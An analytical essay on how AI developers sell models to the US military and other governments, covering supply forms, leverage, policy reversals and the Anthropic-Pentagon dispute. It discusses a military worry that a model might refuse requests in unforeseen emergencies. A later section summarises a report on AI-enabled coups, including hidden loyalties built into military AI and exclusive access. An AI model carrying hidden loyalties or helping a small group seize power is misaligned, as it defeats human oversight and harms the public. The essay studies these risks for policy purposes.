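# Selling AI to governments: developers' incentives, and how profit shapes what they release

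## What AI developers sell to governments

Governments buy artificial intelligence from the same companies that sell it to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and all four have signed agreements with the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic has said that the department uses its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other tasks. These developers also largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release. Sales and releases both bring in money, so a developer might sell a state tools for spying or coercion because the state pays well, or release a model before its safeguards are ready because a competitor is about to release one.

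How far the worry about sales applies depends on what governments get when they buy AI, which is rarely a weapon. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis on Pentagon contract law, defines dual-use technology as technology suited to both civilian and military purposes, and calls AI the "quintessential" case. Private companies fund most AI development with civilian customers in mind, whereas earlier military technologies grew out of defence needs and federal money. A dual-use capability is an ability of a model that serves both civilian and military or harmful ends. For example, a bank can use a model's ability to find software flaws to repair its own systems, and an intelligence agency can use the same ability to break into someone else's. A developer cannot easily build a model that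 helps the bank and is useless to the agency, but it can choose how to supply the model, which largely determines who controls it afterwards.

### Forms of supply

The developer keeps the most control when it sells a subscription. Government staff log in, as private customers do, to a service that runs on computers the developer operates or rents. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic offered US federal agencies such access for $1 per user until the end of October 2026, and then moved to charging by use, with a 40% discount and no minimum spend. The developer can see the traffic as far as its privacy terms allow. The agency can stop using the service, and the developer can close the account. Anthropic says it has done this to private customers, when it cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party and shut down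 state-sponsored hackers who were trying to abuse Claude.

Many agencies prefer to reach a model through a cloud provider they already use, which keeps the developer from seeing how they use it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states in the documentation for Bedrock, its model-hosting service, that it copies the developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or answers. According to AWS's *Data retention* guide, some developers require Amazon's staff to review what customers do as a condition of access, but Amazon does not share the content with those developers. In practice, then, the cloud company can monitor use and stop it. The developer presumably still has contractual power over Amazon, and it can always decline to supply the next version.

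A classified network is a government computer network for secret work. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by Impact Level, and Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, to put AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". On such a network the developer can see very little of how its model is used. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its model, the company has no visibility, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to say this, because it was answering a government claim that it could control how the military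 used Claude, as *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports. But its account is consistent with a report in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unable to tell Bloomberg whether his company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

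Only the Pentagon, then, can stop a model running on its own network. The developer's remaining influence comes from how it trained the model beforehand, above all to refuse certain requests. These refusals don't depend on anyone monitoring the model, though the Pentagon can test for them before deploying it.

That is why it matters when a developer alters a model for government work. Some alterations are mild. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the versions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for sensitive but unclassified work. Google's Gemini came first, and on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, which helps with planning, logistics and administrative documents. Tailored versions can even be less useful to the customer. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent,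 2026), an official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account, and blamed missing features such as the ability to build agents. An alteration that reduced refusals would be more serious. In two documents obtained by The Intercept, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals, though both parties said that these were drafts and that the final contract has no such provision. How well a developer can monitor or stop an altered model depends on the system it runs on, and a developer that has trained out the refusals has given up the one check that would have worked where it cannot monitor use.

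Embedded engineers give the developer back some view of how its model is used. They are the developer's employees, but they work inside the customer's organisation, adapting the model to its tasks. The Intercept found that OpenAI's contract amendment of February 2026 provides for engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that direct US forces in the field. It is doubtful that the company learns much from this, because secrecy rules limit what a cleared engineer may tell head office. An engineer who objects to an operation can withdraw help but has no authority to halt it. The developer is also now helping people use the model as well as selling it, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later.

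An agency with early or exclusive access gets a model before the public does, or instead of the public. It can get this access through safety testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a voluntary scheme, under an executive order of June 2026, in which the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US, tests advanced models. Who can see how the testers use a model depends on whose computers they work on. The developer can end the access whenever its agreement allows, but it cannot take back what the agency has learned. If the agency used the model to find a flaw in a common program, the flaw remains useful to the agency until somebody fixes it.

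The last form of sale is transfer of a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. A developer that publishes its weights makes this transfer to every government at once, including hostile ones. Of the eight companies with classified agreements, Reflection comes closest to this form, since DW describes it as a start-up making open-source AI. Transferring the weights differs less from an ordinary classified deployment than it may seem, because a model cannot run on a closed network without a copy of its weights there. The difference is whether the customer has the right, and the technical access, to open that copy and change it.

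### Leverage, and who holds it over whom

Leverage is the power to make another party act by giving, withholding or threatening to use something it needs or fears. People who argue about AI sales use the word for three different relationships, and a point that is true of one often doesn't apply to the others.

A government that buys AI hopes to gain leverage over rival states. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced its 2025 agreements with developers, its head, Doug Matty, spoke of "strategic advantage over our adversaries" (CDAO, 2025). A model that anyone can subscribe to gives a state little advantage over its rivals unless it puts the model to use faster or combines it with secret data. Early access, exclusive access and altered models therefore matter most for this kind of leverage.

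A developer's leverage over a state comes from the state's dependence on it. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", meaning Anthropic's. The danger he described was that a single supplier might fall behind technically, not that it might make demands, but both risks come from the same dependence. By then about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other companies' models, according to Michael's own estimate in Vincent's report. Anthropic had also publicly promised a smooth transition and continued access in the meantime, which ruled out the threat of cutting off access that would have given it leverage. This sort of leverage looks weak where several developers sell near-substitutes, and would be much stronger if one developer were far ahead.

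The state's leverage over a developer is easier to observe, because the Pentagon used it. After Anthropic insisted on prohibiting two uses of its model, officials dropped a plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil and issued a supply chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier's products from federal systems or contracts on security grounds. But the Pentagon is only one of many government customers. Anthropic says that around 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have grown about eightfold since February 2026, though Business Today notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. If the figures are roughly right, Anthropic has kept other government business despite losing the Pentagon's.

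### How developers came to sell to armies

In 2018 a large AI company could still back out of military work. Google had an 18-month contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage and, according to the Associated Press (2018), improve the targeting of drone strikes. Android Authority (2018) reported that over 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest and around 12 resigned, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports dozens of resignations. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in 2019 because the backlash had been bad for Google. Commercial interest pushed Google away from the Pentagon in this case, because its staff and reputation were then worth more to it than the contract.

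Six days later Google published its AI principles. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technology built or used mainly to hurt people or directly help hurt them, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same document, Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence contracts, took up Maven (Fortune, 2024), and by 2025 the Pentagon was giving its staff access to generative AI through platforms including the Maven Smart System.

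Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (The Intercept, 2024) reported that the new version dropped the words "military and warfare". It kept a rule against using the service to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, a spokesman, said the company wanted clearer rules. He later added that it hoped to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the change allowed it "to have these discussions". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, objected that the new policy emphasised legality, and much warfare is legal. OpenAI's current limits, which Broadband Breakfast quotes from a July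 2026 statement, are narrower on weapons than the 2024 text. They bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", whereas the 2024 rule covered weapons in general.

Google followed on 4 February 2025, when it removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI* post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. They promised to weigh benefits against risks, to respect international law, and to consider whether a project needed custom research or only general-purpose technology. The 2018 principles already contained all of those tests. Google removed the part that ruled out some work regardless of how its benefits compared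 with its risks.

These changes make the companies available to military customers, and Felix came close to saying that this was the purpose. They do not establish that money was the main reason. Google gave a geopolitical reason, and it published its change two weeks into an administration that was friendlier to defence technology and had just withdrawn its predecessor's AI safety order. But Bowne's surveys and interviews, completed before any of these reversals, suggest that commercial AI firms already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer and were held back mainly by its slow and rigid contracting.

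The Pentagon got around that obstacle by using prototype agreements, which have looser rules than standard procurement. DefenseScoop reported the first, with OpenAI, in June 2025. On 14 July the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, under which each company could receive up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a many-step task by itself. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. The contract papers that The Intercept later obtained through a lawsuit cover uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed follow-up agreements for that classified work, but Anthropic refused to sign without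 its two restrictions.

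## Three views on what developers may sell, and on whose terms

Nearly everyone in the argument over military AI accepts that Congress could settle it. Emil Michael of the Pentagon wants no limits beyond those in law, but The Daily Wire quotes him as saying, "If Congress wants to act, great." Dario Amodei, who insisted on limits of his own, thinks Congress should eventually decide the question instead of companies like Anthropic. They disagree about who should decide until Congress acts, now that AI has made some lawful practices far more powerful than they were when Congress last considered them.

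Some people would leave that decision to the elected government that buys the model. Others would let developers sell to democratic governments but prohibit a few uses. A third group trusts neither party, because the developer profits from the sale and the agency works in secret. They want legislation or, failing that, for developers to refuse to sell.

### An elected government should have every lawful use

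Michael made the democratic argument in February 2026, when reporters asked him about the limits Anthropic wanted. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that Congress passes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply. He called it "not democratic" for a company to add its own prohibitions, because it would then be making policy that no voter asked for.

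Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, takes the principle further. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, reports his view that a defence company should let the government decide even which customers it may have, whoever is in the White House. Otherwise, Luckey says, executives end up with "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy", and he thinks Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 was a step towards that. If every American developer followed Luckey's rule, none could simply sell to whichever state paid most, because the US government would choose their customers, but the rule would not limit what the US government itself buys.

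The Pentagon made this view contracting policy in January 2026, when it told officials in a strategy memorandum to put an "any lawful use" term into all contracts within 180 days. Such a term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the developer's policy prohibits it. The memorandum also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to The Hacker News.

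Michael also has a practical complaint, which he explained on a podcast reported by The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. He described a case in which the US has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, a human operator may be unable to pick out the target by eye, and an automatic counterattack carries little risk because it happens in space. In another, a laser could shoot down drones by itself over a base where soldiers are asleep. He says he put such cases to Anthropic one after another, and the company offered him an exception each time. He decided that exceptions could not work because he could not list everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account and says the protections it sought were narrow. Michael's general point is still a good one, because commanders buy equipment partly for emergencies nobody has foreseen,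 and a supplier that has to approve each new use is no help in an emergency.

He also worries that a disapproving company might shut a model down in the middle of an operation. That worry is weaker if Anthropic is right that it has no kill switch. The more likely failure is that the model itself refuses a request in a situation that neither its trainers nor the Pentagon's testers considered.

Another argument rests on custom, since arms makers don't direct the wars in which armies use their products. Jo Ling Kent put this to Amodei in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, pointing out that Boeing builds aircraft for the military and doesn't tell it what to do with them. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes a statement in which the Pentagon refused to let a vendor "insert itself into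 the chain of command". A columnist in The Jerusalem Post wrote more bluntly that a company cannot profit from a $200 million Pentagon contract and then act shocked when the military wants to use the product like a military tool.

This argument is stronger against Anthropic's published usage policy than against the position Amodei defended. The passages that Breaking Defense quotes from the policy forbid customers to use Claude to produce or modify weapons, or to track anyone's location without consent, and they explicitly mention battlefield management. An army could do very little with Claude under those rules. But Amodei asked the Pentagon for only two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. Michael told reporters that he does want guardrails, so long as they are "tuned for military applications", which would put his position closer to Amodei's than their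 language suggests.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, agrees with Michael about the Pentagon, but for a different reason. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, reports that he favours "wide license" for the armed forces because China, Russia and Iran will build the same tools and use them against Americans. He says he would support very heavy legal constraints if he knew that they would not. He is "totally in favor" of limits for agencies that work inside the US, and he thinks Silicon Valley should form a consortium to set them. Michael's complaint about Anthropic would apply equally to that consortium, since nobody would have elected it either. Karp's case therefore depends much more on rivalry with other states than on democratic authority, and it would be weaker wherever those rivals turned out to be behind or willing to agree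 to limits.

According to Fortune (2026), Karp also warned a conference that if Silicon Valley takes away white-collar jobs and turns its back on the military, the government will end up nationalising its technology. Karp has a commercial stake in broad military use of AI, whichever model is used, because Palantir sells the software that runs other companies' models and was the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude.

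#### Does the law already set the limits?

The case for "any lawful use" depends on how good the law is. Michael says the country has a "robust set of laws about surveillance" that went through the democratic process, and that the Pentagon has had regulations on autonomy for years. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department has no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Karp told Mathews there was never any sense that the military would use these products at home.

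Critics answer that American law permits much of what most people would call mass surveillance. Their best example is purchased data. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, notes that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model can automatically assemble millions of them into a picture of any person's life, and can do this for everyone at once. According to CEPA, a think tank, this matters even though the law has not changed, because intelligence agencies never had enough linguists and analysts to study everyone. That shortage protected the people they did not choose to study. AI removes the shortage, so the law is the only protection left.

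Definitions are also a problem. Mike Masnick of the news site Techdirt, quoted in The Hacker News, calls Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, one of the largest loopholes for surveilling Americans' communications. He argues that the government has refined its legal terms over the years to permit such surveillance. If he is right, an official can truthfully say that an agency conducts no mass surveillance, as the agency defines it, even if an ordinary listener would call what it does mass surveillance.

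Michael's own account of the negotiations is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that nobody had domestic use in mind. He told the podcast that one sticking point was that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people". The Pentagon may have had no plans to do so and simply disliked a clause that might cause disputes later, since buyers often resist terms they don't expect to break. But his account does show that the parties disagreed about purchased and public data.

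Michael could reply that if the law allows too much, the people with authority to change it should do so, and a software vendor is not among them. That is a fair answer on who should have the last word, but it is less convincing on accountability, because voters cannot punish a government for a programme they have never heard of. It also treats all existing limits as alike. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, an analysis from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, points out that the main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is internal Pentagon policy and not a statute. The department can therefore rewrite it, and a promise to obey the law limits a buyer less when the buyer writes some of the rules.

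### A developer may sell and still keep some limits

Amodei is enthusiastic about military sales. He believes that democracies must use AI to defeat autocratic rivals, and he boasts that Anthropic was the first frontier developer on classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. He told CBS News that the company accepted 98% or 99% of what the Pentagon wanted to do. He refused two uses, for quite different reasons.

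Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly technical and may be temporary. He supports partially autonomous weapons like those Ukraine uses, and he concedes that democracies may one day need weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. But he says today's models are too unpredictable, and that a weapon might shoot a civilian or its own side, or fail to show the judgement a soldier would. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but he says the Pentagon declined unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. The two sides were far apart. In its January memorandum, the Pentagon asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

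Besides reliability, Amodei worries about who would control the weapons. He asked CBS News viewers to imagine ten million drones coordinated by one person or a handful of people. That army would have almost none of the people who, in an ordinary army, can use common sense and refuse an unlawful order. Even a perfectly reliable system would therefore need some new arrangement for deciding "who is holding the button and who can say no".

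He objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it an abuse of the government's authority "even where it's technically legal". He expects the courts and Congress to address purchased data eventually. Until they do, he would rather not supply the tool that makes this gap in the law matter.

Some support for the technical half of this comes from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven when Google's staff revolted against it. He called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and judged current language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings", Mexico Business News reports, though he wrote that people might assume he would take the Pentagon's side. He has no obvious reason to flatter a company that restricts military use. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said his company shared the limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red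 lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), though OpenAI went on to negotiate a different way of expressing them.

Amodei also told Kent that a private company can decide what to sell, and that a government that dislikes the terms can go to another contractor. He thinks the comparison with Boeing fails because aircraft are an established technology that generals understand, whereas the computing power that goes into AI models doubles every four months. The developer also shapes how a model behaves, so it has a better idea than the customer of what the model can do reliably. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that his limits concern "high-level usage areas" and leave operational decisions to the military.

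That last distinction holds for most military work but is unclear in some cases. A lawyer may read a ban on fully autonomous weapons as a broad category, but for an officer with 90 seconds to stop a missile, it is a decision about that missile. According to Michael, Anthropic was willing to make an exception for that case. If so, the practical conflict was smaller than it sounds, but someone at the company would still have had to interpret the category each time, which is what Michael originally objected to.

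#### Who chose the developer?

The obvious difficulty is that nobody elected Dario Amodei. When Kent asked why Americans should trust the head of a private company over the federal government, Amodei gave the reply about other contractors, then agreed that the arrangement was "not tenable" in the long term. He said that Congress should decide but is slow.

The first half of his reply holds only while other contractors can do the work. Officers had told Amodei that losing Claude would set them back six or 12 months, "maybe longer", so the Pentagon had no easy alternative at the time. But by September it had moved most of its classified work to other models. In this case, a developer's refusal seems to have disrupted the government's work for some months, which is real power but well short of running foreign policy.

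Kent found a weakness in the second half. If the technology keeps advancing faster than Congress can respond, she suggested, Congress will never catch up, and the company's temporary limits will become permanent. Amodei answered that there is "only catching up once", because the issues are few. He offered little reason to expect them to stay few. Models with new abilities will presumably raise new questions about how governments should use them, and by the same reasoning the developer would set its own limits each time.

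A developer that may set its own limits may also drop them, as Google and OpenAI had both done before this dispute began. Keeping limits can also be good for business. O'Brien and Toropin report that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the Pentagon punished Anthropic. The company's executives could hardly have counted on that response, and it doesn't mean they took their stand for publicity. But it does show that profit can encourage restraint when the public is watching and approves, though the public doesn't see what happens on a classified network.

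#### Limits that stop at the border

Amodei's surveillance limit protects only Americans. In the same statement he supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreign nationals. Allied governments have worried about such surveillance since Edward Snowden disclosed the reach of American intelligence collection in 2013. The reasoning behind the limit applies to foreigners too, because if a model can turn scattered records into a complete picture of an American's life, it can do the same for anyone else.

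Amodei does not take up this objection in either statement or in the CBS interview. His best answer would probably be that domestic surveillance does a special kind of harm, because a government that can watch its own voters, journalists and opposition can protect itself from being voted out, while foreigners have their own governments to defend them. This is a good reason for a developer to put the domestic limit first, but not much of a reason to have no foreign limit, particularly for citizens of friendly democracies, who are not the autocratic adversaries Amodei has in mind.

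Protecting foreigners may also serve American interests. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that a rival state might attack first if it believed American AI threatened its survival, even if it was wrong. The US could therefore make itself safer by credibly promising not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. Keeping AI companies formally separate from the government would do little to reassure rivals. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. They add that such promises are hard to believe because the gains from breaking them grow as the technology improves, and the officials who made them will be replaced by others who may want different things. One measure they sketch, which a developer could carry out, is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty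 into the specifications that govern how models behave. They say that restraint may not be the best strategy but that it should be compared with the others.

Turnover among officials also complicates Luckey's position that companies should supply whichever administration is in office. A developer that provides a capability under one president cannot know how the next will use it.

### Neither a profiting seller nor a secret agency should set the terms

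Rosen thinks the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon distracted people from a larger failure, which is that private companies were writing usage policies for war because no legislature had. She thinks contracts are no substitute for governance because they are fragile and private. The administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the contract in July 2025, then rejected them six months later. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hurriedly, in private and without congressional oversight, so the public could not judge the terms or how they were reached.

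Rosen, unlike Michael and Amodei, dwells on how armies already use AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran to support decisions and generate lists of targets, with a human somewhere in the process. Amodei's limit wouldn't cover these systems because they aren't fully autonomous weapons, and Rosen says that law and policy have barely dealt with the harm to civilians. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* that when AI selects hundreds of targets and the operator has little time, it is "almost impossible" for that person to check them properly. The operator may then formally comply with a rule requiring human approval of each strike by just clicking through a list.

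Tech Policy Press published a constitutional version of the argument. The US Supreme Court has held that questions of great political and economic significance belong to Congress, not the executive, and the governance of frontier AI is plainly such a question. On this reasoning, the Pentagon's appeal to democracy supports leaving the decision to elected legislators, and an executive agency cannot claim their authority merely because they have not yet acted.

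#### Exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to distrust the arrangement even when buyer and seller both mean well. It examines how a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and any of these people can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check.

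They describe several ways it could happen. A head of state might replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Insiders at a developer might build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later relies on. The route most relevant to sales is what they call exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government control abilities in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion or cyber offence that nobody else can match. Those people could then increase their power step by step until no other institution could stop them.

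A contract can give one customer exclusive access to a model without anyone breaking a law or intending harm when they sign it. A developer might judge a model too dangerous for the public and supply it to a single agency, and may well do so out of caution. But the agency would then have a model that courts, legislators, journalists and opposition parties could neither use nor defend against. An "any lawful use" term does nothing to prevent this. Amodei's two limits do little to prevent it, because they restrict what a customer does with a model, not how many customers have one.

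Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly propose ways to spread control. They say developers should share their most capable systems with several independent parties, train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy it for critical systems from several suppliers. By that last standard, the Pentagon's move from one supplier for classified work to many was an improvement, whatever one thinks of the terms. Their analysis also warns people who want developers to refuse that if all the scrupulous companies withdraw, the government is left with one or two unscrupulous suppliers, in a position nobody should want them to have.

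All of this is a forecast about AI that outperforms people at most of the relevant work, and no one has carried out a coup of this kind. But even if a coup is unlikely, the argument depends only on the claim that unequal access to powerful systems makes abuse easier, which is hard to dispute.

#### Employees who asked their companies to refuse

The people who build the models have made the case for refusal most persistently, though they have not all asked for the same thing. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* (2026) reports that they asked their leaders to stand together in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The Decoder (2026) reported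 an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 in total by 10 March. More than 100 of Google's AI employees sent a separate letter to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. These signatories shared Amodei's view of what a developer should do and wanted the whole industry to adopt it.

In April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, went further and asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down all classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human control. The organisers replied that nobody could enforce this language because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders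 to impose controls on its AI systems. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one of them said. If the organisers are right, a developer can't really take Amodei's position on classified work and has to either trust the customer or stay out.

Others would set different limits. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice ask for no AI "for violence, surveillance, or mass deportation", and want working groups of non-managers to have a large say in how their parts of the company use AI. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* notes that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned Google for dropping its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Employees, like executives, are not elected. Their claim to be heard comes from knowing the models and having less to gain from the sale, but neither gives them authority over what an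 army may do.

Google signed the deal anyway. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he fought the deal from the inside and concludes that powerful people and institutions failed to keep their ethical promises under pressure. Two more researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch said that Google's oversight was not meaningful enough for classified settings. Sofia Liguori said that the company's technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) stresses that she left over current contracts, not speculative fears about AI. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and that staff have protected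 ways to raise concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

#### Slow legislatures and willing rivals

Sales continue while everyone waits for legislation, and if one developer refuses to sell, another makes the sale. OpenAI announced its agreement hours after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The Pentagon also lost a supplier for Maven in 2018, but kept the programme because Palantir took it over.

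The signatories of the February letter anticipated this and offered an answer, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog. They wrote that the Pentagon was dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if none of them knew where the others stood. If companies could see that their rivals would also refuse, each could refuse without that fear.

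Whether that is true depends on what the companies want. Suppose two developers can each sell or refuse. If each would rather see both refuse than be the only seller, the only obstacle is fear that the other will sell, and a public letter that removes that fear could solve the problem. But if each would rather be the only seller, knowing that the other will refuse makes selling more attractive, since the contract is bigger and nobody else is bidding. In that case, knowing the other's plans doesn't help, and only a rule that binds both companies will work. The events of 2026 look more like the second case. They don't prove it, because OpenAI and Google both say that their contracts kept restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so neither would accept that it gave in.

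A statute would bind every American developer at once, so it is the natural remedy for this problem and a better one than Karp's consortium, whose members could leave to take a tempting contract. But it would not bind developers in China, and Karp would say that this settles the matter. He has a serious point about autonomous weapons, and Amodei partly agrees with him. The point hardly applies to domestic surveillance because, as Amodei told Kent, spying on Americans does not help the US catch up with anybody.

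Without a law, a developer's refusal to sell has less value than its supporters sometimes suggest. The Google staff who wrote in April said that turning down classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google would not "become associated with such harms". They were right about Google's part in the harm, but it is still an open question whether refusal would leave the people harmed any better off.

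### The facts that divide them

Evidence will not settle whether a foreigner's privacy matters as much as a citizen's, or how far a soldier's safety justifies a risk to civilians. But each position also depends on checkable claims about how companies and governments behave.

Amodei's position works only if developers keep their limits even when doing so loses them money. If companies usually give way to a large enough offer from a state, or to the fear of losing one, their limits will last only until that happens. The limits must also work on computers the developer cannot see. If they don't, the Google employees are right that his middle position isn't possible for classified work.

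Michael's position depends on the law restraining agencies that operate in secret, including when they receive models that the public does not have. Exclusive access would matter little if courts and legislators could find out in time to act, but a great deal if they learned of it years later or never.

The case for legislation or refusal holds only if one of them changes what governments can obtain. If a developer's refusal only moves the contract to the next bidder, the case depends mostly on statutes, and on whether existing ones have gaps that a willing buyer and seller can use.

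Whether to trust developers' judgement of what their models can do safely matters to all three views. Amodei says that developers are good judges of this, and Michael's critics rely on that judgement when they cite it against him. Developers make the same kind of judgement every time they release a model to the public, under pressure from competitors and from investors who want revenue. How honestly they have judged those releases is some guide to how far to trust their judgement when the customer is an army.

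## Would a developer sell to the highest-bidding state?

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The Newyorker in April 2026 that in 2017, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit looking for money, its executives discussed starting a bidding war between rival states. They dropped the idea, and there is no public evidence that any developer has tried it since. The episode is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a developer would treat rival governments as competing customers, but OpenAI disputes the details.

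### The "countries plan"

Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. In an early presentation, Hedley told executives how OpenAI might help avert a catastrophic arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman kept going back to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

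According to several people interviewed by Farrow and Marantz, and to records from the time, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could make a great deal of money by having rival powers such as China and Russia compete for its technology, possibly in an auction. Hedley understood the reasoning to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons. He was appalled, and asked what would happen if they sold the technology to Putin.

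The idea became known inside the company as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, said the goal was to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", so that a country would feel in danger if it didn't pay. Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thinks Sam Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of causing a war between great powers.

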